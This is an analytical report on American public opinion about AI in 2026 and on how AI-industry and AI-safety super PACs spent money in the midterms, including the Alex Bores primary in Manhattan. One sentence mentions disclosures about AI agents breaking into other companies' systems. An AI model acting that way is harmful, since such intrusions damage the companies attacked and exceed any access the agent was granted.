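*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) looked more closely at this political difference. It used 12,385 articles about AI's harms from six countries, including 7,893 from 69 American outlets. Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website, had rated each outlet's political leaning. GPT-4o did better this time, agreeing closely with human readers on a test sample of 300 harms.

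| Harm mentioned | Left-wing US outlets | Right-wing US outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by malicious actors | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |

Right-wing and left-wing outlets covered different kinds of AI bias, which helps explain the surprising result in the second row. Right-wing outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets wrote about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error, and about mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour. A legislator who promised to stop "AI bias" could please both audiences without either realizing that the other expected something different.

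In covering AI safety, left-wing outlets wrote about unreliable chatbots, while right-wing outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control, though only about 460 of the articles came from outlets classified as right-wing. The right-wing coverage may have made it easier for groups such as Humans First to find conservative support.

### Panic or hype?

The complaint about panic has some basis, since journalists wrote more about danger after ChatGPT's release, and in vaguer terms. But fewer than 3% of the AI articles in the 27-country sample mentioned an existential risk, and 62% described no harm at all. Most of the harms that did appear were familiar, such as fraud, lost jobs and invasions of privacy.

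The complaint about hype also has support. Ryazanov and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that most studies had judged coverage of AI positive overall. In the 27-country sample, about half of the articles that described effects of AI on people mentioned no harmful ones.

A study of 30 years of British and American news, cited by Ryazanov and colleagues, found that the ten most cited AI scholars received 70% of the attention. Women made up only 6% of the experts, and reporters favoured people from industry over academics. In their own analysis, Ryazanov and colleagues found that coverage after ChatGPT's release contained more reported statements and more mentions of leaders, including chief executives and politicians. That fits the present-harm critics' view that executives get heard, although some of the new statements were ChatGPT's own output.

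Nobody seems to have published a similar count for 2026, so it is unclear whether protesters and dissenting employees now get as much coverage as company bosses.

Counting how many articles cover each subject can't show whether coverage is fair. An article in which an executive warns of extinction supports complaints of both alarmism and hype, because it may frighten readers and also make the executive's product seem powerful. Whether the article is alarmist depends on how large the danger is, which the two coalitions dispute.

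### How worried people are

In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 U.S. adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. More than half (52%) were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). A year earlier, 50% were more concerned than excited, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026), which also reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed.

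*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February and found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. About six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.

Most Americans still want the government to do more to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports a University of Pennsylvania survey of 1,320 adult citizens in June and July. When asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI, 68% chose too little and 8% chose too much. Democrats favored regulation more than Republicans did, but 58% of Republicans also chose too little.

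Gallup got a similar result in 2025 when it asked people to choose between safety rules and faster development. It found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed down, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules.

Opponents of strong rules can also find some support in these surveys. In February and March, 52% of Annenberg's respondents thought the federal government should take the lead on regulating AI and only 15% chose the states, according to the survey's topline report. Another 33% were not sure, which suggests that many people had never thought about it. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose the federal government. The preference for federal leadership resembles the opponents' request for a single national standard, but the question did not cover overriding state laws or how strict the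 federal rules should be.

Public concern about AI varies widely by risk. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos. In the poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. This is part of the reason campaigners for strong rules talk more about familiar harms than about extinction.

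A third of the country saw a high risk of extinction, which is still a lot of people, though some of them may have been thinking of how bad it would be rather than how likely. Democrats were more likely to give this answer (40%) than Republicans (24%). Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often, so one might expect the reverse if people simply absorbed what their side's outlets published.

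### What happens when the question changes

Campaigners can choose among very different numbers for what looks like the same opinion. Two polls in 2026 asked whether AI was good or bad for society:

| | Pew, February | ABC, *Post* and Ipsos, October |
|---|---|---|
| What people judged | AI's impact on society over the next 20 years | Whether AI is a good or bad thing for society |
| Negative or bad | 40% | 57% |
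| Positive or good | 16% | 42% |
| Equally positive and negative | 31% | No figure reported |
| Not sure | 13% | No figure reported |

Pessimists outnumber optimists by five to two in Pew's version and have a modest majority in the other. The main difference is probably that Pew let people choose a middle answer or say they were unsure, and 44% did so.

If opinion did not change between February and October, asking people to pick a side added 17 points to the negative answer and 26 to the positive one, so about 60% of the people in the middle leaned positive. A supporter of strong rules could accurately quote Pew to show that few people expect AI to help society, and an opponent could just as accurately quote the later poll to show that four in ten think it does. Some of the difference may also be real, since the polls were eight months apart and people may think differently about AI today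 than about AI in 20 years.

The same problem affects comparisons over time. NDTV Profit reports that two-thirds of voters in NBC's November exit poll thought AI would harm society more than help it. The polls that found 40% in February, 57% in October and two-thirds in November asked different questions, and the last covered only people who voted, so the figures don't reliably show a collapse in opinion of AI.

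Regulation polls vary in the same way. Columbia Gorge News (2026) reports a June poll of 2,585 registered voters for The Center Square, a conservative-leaning news service, in which 45% thought there was "too little" government regulation of AI. That is 23 points below Annenberg's figure from about the same time. The three answers that Columbia Gorge News gives add up to 81%, so 19% presumably had no opinion, compared with about 1% who were not sure in Annenberg's survey. Among people who gave an opinion, 56% chose "too little" in the Center Square poll and 69% did in Annenberg's, a gap of about 14 points.

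Annenberg surveyed adult citizens, not just registered voters, which may explain some of the remaining difference between the polls. It also asked what the government had "done", while The Center Square asked about the amount of "government regulation", a phrase many conservatives dislike. In both polls, people who wanted more regulation outnumbered those who wanted less by more than three to one.

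Questions about China are even more sensitive to wording. When Annenberg asked about AI's likely impact on "U.S. competition with China", 5% expected a positive impact and 43% a negative one. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports an April poll of 1,001 registered voters in which 38% thought AI helped American competitiveness with other countries and 32% thought it hurt. Some of Annenberg's respondents may have meant that AI would make the rivalry more dangerous, not that America would lose it. Neither question measures whether the race with China persuades voters to oppose strong rules.

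Polls that advocacy groups commission have a further problem, because the sponsor can describe a policy in its own terms and withhold disappointing results. Both coalitions described SB 1047 in their own terms when they polled on it. CalChamber, which opposed the bill, commissioned a poll telling Californians that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed state bureaucrats, although the bill's $100 million threshold would have spared almost all of them. In that poll, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours strong rules, found clear majorities for the bill after telling respondents that it would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken precautions.

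Few Californians knew the bill well enough to notice what either description left out, so each poll mostly measured reactions to its own summary. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 poll has the same weakness, because its 80–10 result was for a similarly favourable description of the institute's own vision. Sponsorship alone doesn't make these results false, and polls by Annenberg and Gallup also show large majorities for regulation. Advocates of strong rules therefore probably have real public support but exaggerate its size.

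### How much AI counts at the ballot box

People can favour regulation without basing their vote on it. Political scientists call an issue's weight in people's decisions its salience, and two exit-poll results from November 2026 seem to conflict on how salient AI was.

Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters told NBC that data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, for a total of 56%. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also puts the share at over half, but this may not be independent confirmation because American networks usually share their exit-poll interviews.

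By contrast, AI does not appear in CNN's figures. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) lists the top concerns as the economy (39%), democracy (32%), immigration (14%), health care (8%), foreign policy (4%) and crime (3%). These add up to 100%, leaving no share for AI.

The same voter could have given both answers. CNN's figures count only a voter's top concern, and AI was apparently not on the list. NBC let voters rate each factor separately, so they could call several major, and many did. CBS News (2026) reports that roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, about the same as the cost of living. Compared with those numbers, 56% means that data centres mattered to many people but decided few votes by themselves. The categories also overlap, since a voter who blamed a data centre for a high electricity bill may have chosen the economy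 as their top concern.

The larger difficulty is that data centres and AI safety are separate issues. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers, reports that 65% of the 1,000 adults they polled in August opposed data centres in their communities. When the researchers asked people to give reasons in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers.

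Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' fear of being replaced by AI. He campaigns on AI safety, so he has an interest in reading the result that way. The open-ended answers give him some support, but most people who explained their opposition objected to the data centre itself.

Local votes are another sign of strong feeling. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that limited data centres, according to Talking Points Memo. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that some were outright bans while others only required approval or changed zoning. Cato, a libertarian think tank, opposes a national ban, but its caution is sensible because measures usually reach the ballot where opposition is already organised.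 The results are therefore weak evidence of opinion in the average town.

In the survey, people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and background. The researchers call this an association. The issue may have won Democrats some votes, but people who had already decided to vote Democratic may also have adopted their candidates' view of it.

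None of these results measures how many people based their vote on the laws that most divide the coalitions, such as testing rules for frontier models. Even voters who cared about those laws might not have known which party to support. When Fox News asked in April which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error.

### What changed people's minds

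Only a few pollsters have asked the same question about AI more than once. Their results show when opinion changed, which helps narrow down the possible causes.

| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 38%, December 2022 | 52%, August 2023 |
| The same question (Pew) | 50%, June 2025 | 52%, June 2026 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years (Pew) | 64%, 2024 | 71%, June 2026 |
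| AI's impact on the US will be negative (Annenberg) | 42%, February–March 2026 | 39%, June–July 2026 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 65%, February–March 2026 | 68%, June–July 2026 |
| Opposed to new data centres nearby (Annenberg) | 49%, February–March 2026 | 61%, June–July 2026 |

General concern about AI jumped in the first eight months of 2023 and has hardly changed since. During those months, ChatGPT spread, news coverage of AI surged, and the pause letter and the extinction statement came out, so nobody can now separate their effects. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that reading a few headlines about AI catastrophe can shift opinion slightly, at least briefly.

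Overall concern about AI was no higher in June 2026 than in August 2023, even though campaigners for strong rules raised far more money in 2025 and 2026 than in 2023 and spent more of it on reaching the general public. This is hard to reconcile with Sacks's claim that "propaganda money" made Americans distrust AI. It also suggests that advertisements about jobs and innovation did not reassure them, as some had hoped. The two campaigns might have cancelled each other out, but such an even balance would be a coincidence.

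Pew found that concern about AI rose mainly in the first two years among people aged 30 and over but kept rising among those under 30, reaching 55% in 2026. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 61% in 2024 to 73%. The obvious explanation is that they fear AI will take jobs, though not necessarily their own. In Annenberg's spring survey, 29% of adults under 30 worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI, compared with 44% of those aged 30 to 49.

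Opposition to local data centres changed most and fastest. Among the 1,241 people who took part in both Annenberg surveys, it rose by 12.5 points, with a margin of error of about 3.6, so the increase did not come from a different mix of respondents. Opposition rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 41% to 57% among people aged 65 or over, so the increase was not limited to Democrats or the young.

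The same people's views on AI's overall impact and on regulation did not change significantly. If a national campaign had persuaded them that AI was dangerous, those views should have changed too. Building plans, electricity bills and local protests are therefore more likely causes than warnings about superintelligence. New York and Texas also paused permits for large data centres, but politicians may have been following public opinion as much as leading it. Annenberg did not test any of these explanations.

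Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to reduce the opposition. In the summer survey, 60% of heavy users opposed a data centre in their area, almost the same share as among people who had not used AI in the past month. Heavy users were less likely to expect AI to harm the country (29%, compared with 54% of non-users), and the gap remained after the researchers allowed for age, party and other differences. But using AI may not be the cause, since optimists are more likely to try it. Pew found that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though it changed the question slightly, and overall concern did not fall.

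The effect of the hacking incidents on public opinion is harder to assess. According to NDTV Profit, Americans' concern "compounded" over the year because of data centres and a series of hacks. That is plausible. In an ABC poll in October, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, which suggests that the news had reached people, but there is no earlier result for the same question to compare it with. Pew finished its interviews in June and Annenberg finished on 19 July, before most of the disclosures about AI agents breaking into other companies' systems.

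Some apparent changes in public opinion about AI may reflect views of the president rather than of AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats are now less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. In 2024, when Biden was in office, Democrats were more confident than Republicans. This reversal is not visible in the overall share with little or no confidence, which rose only from 62% to 67%.

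To measure the campaigns' own effect, researchers would need to compare people who saw the advertisements with similar people who did not. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute began its Protect What's Human campaign in only five states. The same survey in those states and in similar ones, before and after the advertisements ran, would have given a rough estimate of their effect, but no such comparison appears to have been published.

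## What the campaign money did in the 2026 elections

Nobody has published a survey that isolates the advertisements' effect on opinion, so the best evidence of what the money did comes from the races. The two AI networks each spent millions on opposite sides of the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district on 23 June 2026. The district covers the middle of Manhattan and is so heavily Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to reach Congress.

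### Why Leading the Future picked Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, was the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. The legislature passed a strong version in 2025. According to Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, it would have required companies with more than $100 million in revenue to publish security protocols, report serious safety incidents to the state attorney general, and ensure that their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of economic losses above $1 billion. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a milder version that December. It is close to California's SB 53 but sets a stricter deadline for reporting serious incidents, 72 hours rather than the 15 days California normally allows.

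Bores wanted Congress to go further. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*, he proposed independent safety tests for frontier models and contingency plans that might include a kill switch. In April he also proposed taxing AI use and equity in the leading firms to pay people who had lost their jobs to AI.

Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would keep Bores out of Congress. It promised to oppose candidates "who play political games with the future of American leadership" on AI, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Bores was also a convenient target for reasons the network did not mention. Representative Jerry Nadler's retirement had left an open seat and a crowded field in a city full of national reporters, and Bores already looked likely to lose. Bettors on the prediction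 market Kalshi gave him a 10% chance that month and gave Micah Lasher, Nadler's chosen successor, 61%. A group that wants politicians to fear it can gain from opposing a likely loser, provided that people credit the group with the defeat.

The first advertisement appeared on 10 December, when Hochul had not yet signed the RAISE Act, so the network may have wanted her to notice it too.

### Bores's years at Palantir

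In that first advertisement, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, did talk about AI, accusing Bores of empowering "dysfunctional bureaucrats" who would "crush innovation" and cost New York jobs. It also claimed that Bores had the backing of groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of FTX. Popular Information judged that claim inaccurate. Bores had received donations from people associated with effective altruism, and Bankman-Fried had given money to effective altruist groups before his arrest, but that doesn't make him a funder of Bores's supporters.

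Think Big spent nearly $120,000 on that advertisement and soon turned to ICE, a subject that mattered more to Manhattan Democrats. In January it spent $326,000 promoting a claim that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE", according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). Bores sent a cease-and-desist letter, calling the claim false and defamatory. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future replied that Bores should disclose all the work he had done at Palantir and how much it had paid him.

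City & State's *Alex Bores' work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026) reports that Bores joined Palantir in November 2014, when ICE was already a client, and left in March 2019 as one of a few people leading its federal work. He says he never worked on the ICE contract, only on others, including one for the Justice Department, and that he refused a request to add immigration work to the Justice Department contract. City & State reported nothing that contradicts him. The evidence supports the claim that he held a senior job at a company that worked for ICE, but not that he built ICE's technology.

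His own account also has a weak point. He said in 2022 that he quit when Palantir decided to renew the contract without the safeguards he had recommended, but the renewal came in August 2019, five months after he left for another company. His campaign says he saw it coming. He also stayed for more than a year after The Intercept reported in 2017 that ICE's deportation officers were using Palantir's system. He may well have objected in private, but the evidence for that is his word and his spokeswoman's.

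### Totals for one primary

The AI groups spent about $27 million on the race, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent at least another $10 million supporting Lasher. The table uses Transformer's figures.

| Who spent | For what | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big, part of Leading the Future | Against Bores | Over $8 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of Public First | For Bores | Over $13 million |
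| You Can Push Back, funded by Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| Dream NYC, funded by AI workers and others | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| Michael Bloomberg | For Lasher | At least $10 million |

Other accounts give slightly different totals. Politico counted more than $18 million for Bores, about $12 million of it from Public First, while Transformer counted more than $19 million. Super PACs keep reporting purchases until the vote and amend their reports afterwards, so counts made a few days apart rarely match. In November, NDTV Profit put Public First's share at $15 million. That figure may include costs such as polling, which the group would not have to report as spending on a particular candidate.

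The headline *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) attributes the whole sum to the two companies. But Anthropic had barred the use of its donations in elections, and OpenAI says it gave Leading the Future nothing. The money came from people close to the companies and from undisclosed donors to Public First.

### Rival explanations for the result

Lasher won with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, took 11%, Nina Schwalbe 7% and George Conway 6%.

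The simplest explanation for Bores's loss is that the attacks worked. Some polls in May had him ahead, and $8 million of hostile advertising could explain a gap as small as four points. The advertisements decided the race if they moved just over 2% of voters from Bores to Lasher.

Skeptics point out that Lasher started well ahead. He had worked for both Nadler and Hochul, who endorsed him, and Bloomberg alone spent more to help him than Leading the Future spent to hurt Bores. An independent poll in April showed Bores nine points behind.

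Nathan Calvin of Encode argues that the attacks on Bores helped him. Calvin told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future intervened, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Kalshi's odds fit this account. Between November and the day before the vote, while Leading the Future was attacking him, Bores's chance rose from 10% to 31%. Lasher's rose from 61% to 68%, and everyone else's combined chance fell from 29% to 1%. But over the same months, Bores's supporters spent more than two dollars for every dollar spent against him, mostly near the end. Because the attacks, the friendly advertisements and the free press coverage came together, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

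The networks' own polls conflicted. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reported that in March, when the two networks had spent a combined $2.55 million, Public First released a poll that showed Bores in the lead and Leading the Future released one that did not.

Whatever caused Bores's defeat, Leading the Future gained less from it than the headlines suggested. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, wants a national moratorium on building data centres. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wasn't "crazy to argue" that the network should have backed Bores. However, a legislator who votes for AI rules is less of a threat to the industry than one who makes them his main cause. In Manhattan, Public First failed to elect "a vocal AI regulation champion", which Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology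 trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg had been its goal.

### The results in November

Democrats won decisively on 3 November, taking the House and several seats in states that had seemed safely Republican. NDTV Profit published the fullest count of the networks' results a few days later.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Over $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
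| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41 |
| Not yet called | None reported | 2 |
| Share elected | 59% | 85%, or up to 90% with the last two |

One of the two uncalled races was Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi.

Public First's most important winners were two politicians who had helped write state AI laws. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will take the San Francisco seat of Nancy Pelosi, who opposed SB 1047. Public First passed $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's 2024 law, won the state's closely divided 8th district after making AI regulation central to his campaign. Public First's Republican arm did worse, and several of its candidates lost.

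Leading the Future's worst defeat was in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Republican Senator Darline Graham, whom it backed, lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who campaigned for stronger protection of children online. The lowest published figure for the spending on Graham, just over $2 million, counts only American Mission, the network's Republican arm. The highest, $4.8 million, also includes the closely linked Building the Future. Two Republican candidates for the House, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, also lost after receiving more than $500,000 each.

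By October, Guardrails Alliance had found enough money to campaign against Flint and Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California. Both men lost, Gomez to Angela Gonzalez-Torres, whom the group spent $300,000 to support. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* puts the group's spending at over $1 million against each man, while UA.News puts it at over $1 million against the two combined. Both cite TechCrunch, so one of them has probably misread it.

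Flint's defeat shows how hard it is to assign credit. Guardrails Alliance opposed him, but he was also a Republican in a very bad year for Republicans. So were Graham, Buckhout and the Republicans whom Public First supported.

### Why the national totals disagree

Published totals for AI money in the elections vary even more than those for the Bores race.

- In June the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) counted over $37 million from the two networks.
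- Five days later Rogelberg, using Transformer's data, gave over $50 million for super PACs on both sides.
- In July WYSU (2026) carried a figure of $43.3 million from the research group OpenSecrets, for congressional races only.
- In October The Intercept counted $50.7 million from the two largest networks in the primaries, according to HR NEWS.

Some of these counts leave out smaller groups such as Dream NYC, and some leave out state races. They also rely on different parts of the same filings. Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that super PACs report independent expenditures, the money spent for or against a named candidate, separately from their other payments. Those other payments include salaries, polling and transfers to sister groups.

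Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to UA.News, but its total by November was at least $54 million. In July, Citation Needed calculated that the network had $51.2 million left by subtracting its independent expenditures from the money it had raised. But Leading the Future had reported only $31.5 million in cash at the end of June. Roughly $20 million had therefore been spent on other things or moved to affiliates, which explains most of the gap between the primary spending and the November total. Later spending on Graham and on safe seats would account for much of the rest.

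Fairshake, the crypto committee, and Elon Musk each outspent the AI networks that year by any of these measures. Fairshake spent $166 million and Musk spent more than $445 million.

### Why 41 wins out of 48 prove little

A win rate measures influence only if the candidates would otherwise have lost. Suppose that 38 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates each had a 97% chance of winning without its help, and that the other ten each had a 40% chance. If the network had spent nothing, the expected number of winners would still have been 38 × 0.97 + 10 × 0.4, or about 40.9.

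If each of Public First's 17 candidates had a 45% chance of winning without its help, about eight would have been expected to win. Its ten wins would then be two more than expected, and Public First would have the better claim to influence despite its lower win rate. Even that would be weak evidence, since chance alone would produce ten or more wins nearly one time in five. These odds are invented, but they show that a network could win 85% of its races without affecting any of them, and that one winning 59% could have had a real effect.

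There is good evidence that Leading the Future chose likely winners. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reports that it supported Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, both Trump-endorsed front-runners, in their Senate primaries. Miller and colleagues report that both networks largely withdrew from general elections, and that Leading the Future's remaining candidates were mostly in seats that looked safe. The Intercept found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections, though it published its analysis on 29 October, too early to include all the money for Graham. Daily Caller News Foundation, citing WIRED, reports that most of the competitive candidates Leading the Future backed lost.

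The strongest reply is that primaries matter in safe seats. If a district always elects a Republican, the primary decides who represents it, and few people vote in primaries, so a small amount of money may affect the result. By this measure, the network's early record looked impressive. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that in March the network won all three races in Republican seats where it had invested at least $500,000 each. By July it had won 25 of the 26 primaries that had taken place, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, and Public First had won 10 of 11.

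But a group can also back likely winners in a primary. In Montana, Al Olszewski told the Los Angeles Times that he "got crushed" by Flint, who had $877,000 of the network's advertising behind him. Flint also had Trump's endorsement and won by 30 points, so he would very probably have won anyway. The network's one losing candidate, Jesse Jackson Jr., had received $1.4 million. Money more plausibly made a difference for Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who narrowly survived a primary after Public First spent $1.6 million on her behalf.

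A recorded victory may also do little for a group's policy goals. Citation Needed's *Elections* marks an industry group's goal as achieved if the candidate it supported won or the one it opposed lost. Bores's defeat therefore counts as a success for Leading the Future, even though a co-sponsor of his law won the seat. In Florida, the network spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but supports state AI rules that its donors oppose. He had signalled that support by August, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Public First also advertised for him, so both networks can claim his win.

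### A better test

To estimate the money's effect, a researcher would compare candidates who received it with similar candidates who did not, taking into account each candidate's chances before the money arrived. Race ratings from before the spending could be used to estimate those chances, but the ratings in Citation Needed's database are from 20 and 23 October, when months of advertising could already have affected them.

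The comparison should use vote shares rather than wins, because a rise from 60% to 65% is as large as one from 48% to 53%, but only the second adds a win. It should also account for the national swing to the Democrats.

Even so, donors may know things that ratings miss, such as a candidate's private polls. Researchers could get around this by comparing neighbouring places in the same district that belong to different television markets. If the networks bought advertisements in only one of those markets, voters in both places would face the same candidates, but only one group would see the networks' advertisements. Political scientists have studied presidential campaigns this way. The method would not work in Manhattan, which is all in one market, but a network could still learn something there by mailing leaflets to a random half of its list and comparing the two halves' turnout or survey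 answers.

### Could the money work without changing results?

Changing who wins may not be the main purpose of the spending. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that it is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future's signal is that it will spend against legislators who regulate AI without the industry, and Public First's is that it will support them. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, accused Leading the Future of trying to intimidate legislators into "not sticking their necks out".

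How frightening the threat is to a legislator depends on how likely the network is to attack and how much harm an attack would do. Both looked smaller after June. Leading the Future ended that month with enough cash for three more campaigns like the one against Bores, at $8 million each. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to run another like it. The attack had also attracted help for Bores. His allies outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, and Public First's organisers told Axios that anger at the industry's tactics had contributed to the $20 million they raised in ten days around the primary. An ambitious legislator could reasonably conclude that the risk of being attacked was worth taking.

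Some politicians acted as if they had reached that conclusion. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, criticised AI super PACs throughout his campaign for the state Senate, which he won. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden who works for a progressive group that favours this outcome, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of angering voters than of the industry's money.

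These people were not deterred, but a search for such examples is bound to find some. A legislator who decides against sponsoring a bill leaves no record. Researchers could look for that effect by comparing how many AI bills legislators sponsored before and after November 2025, when the network named Bores as a target, and checking whether sponsorship fell most among those about to face a primary. The same comparison for bills on other technology issues would show whether legislators were becoming more cautious in general.

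Money can also buy attention without any threat. Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* describes a politician with an obscure bill to consider and many callers, who remembers that one of them donated and takes that call first. This may be enough for a network with 41 friendly members to weaken a bill. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". But the 60-vote requirement also makes it hard to pass a federal law that overrides the states, and without one the laws of California and New York remain in force.

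### Running against the money

Bores made his opponents' spending part of his campaign from the beginning. He thanked the super PAC for its "partnership" in drawing attention to AI regulation and called its donors "AI Goliaths". Fortune (2026) reported that during a televised debate, three of the five commercials in one break were about him. In one of the ads supporting him, a robotic voice introduced itself as the AI super PAC "designed to destroy Alex Bores".

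Demand Progress, a progressive organisation, launched a tracker to help voters follow Leading the Future's spending, which Common Dreams described in June. The network's three largest beneficiaries at that point were all Democrats, which was awkward for candidates whose voters disliked its Republican donors. The network had also faced complaints from the right. A person close to Trump told NBC News that hiring Vlasto, a former Democratic aide, was "a slap in the face".

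Every side could make this kind of attack. During the same debate break, Think Big told viewers that corporate interests had "bought and sold" Bores, who had over $19 million of support from AI-linked groups. On election night, Lasher promised the two big AI companies that he would not take his cues "from either of you". Voters who disliked AI money had a good reason to choose Lasher if they didn't mind Bloomberg's $10 million, so it is unclear whether the issue helped him or Bores more.

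By autumn, Democrats across the country were using the theme. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, after winning easily, attacked "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that their own creation could cause human extinction. Bores said an alliance with the worst parts of the industry was "kryptonite for a campaign", but many candidates with such an alliance won, including most of those Leading the Future backed.

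### What the networks claimed, and their plans

In June Brad Carson of Public First called Bores's loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it had shown how much money supporters of AI safety could raise. Kovacevich replied that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed". Leading the Future's statement that night did not celebrate the result or mention Bores by name, but promised support for policymakers who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

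After November Carson claimed "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That is hard to reconcile with the results, in which 41 of the industry network's candidates won seats and only ten of his did. His winners did include Wiener and Rutinel, who know the subject and intend to legislate on it. Leading the Future also claimed success, but some of the winners it backed have promised it little. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" and said that AI could "destroy our kids". Shaunna Thomas, the founder of Guardrails Alliance, called siding with the technology industry an "absolute catastrophe" for Republicans. But Republicans lost for many reasons, and her group was involved in few of the races.

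Leading the Future intends to keep spending in the 2028 campaign, and Guardrails Alliance plans to keep opposing industry-backed candidates. Ron Conway, who has stopped giving to Leading the Future, has started a separate effort to repair relations between Silicon Valley and the Democrats. Carson expects AI safety to be a test for politicians of both parties in 2028 and says he would welcome "another fight like Bores". In July he planned for Public First to spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms, but it backed 17 candidates for Congress.
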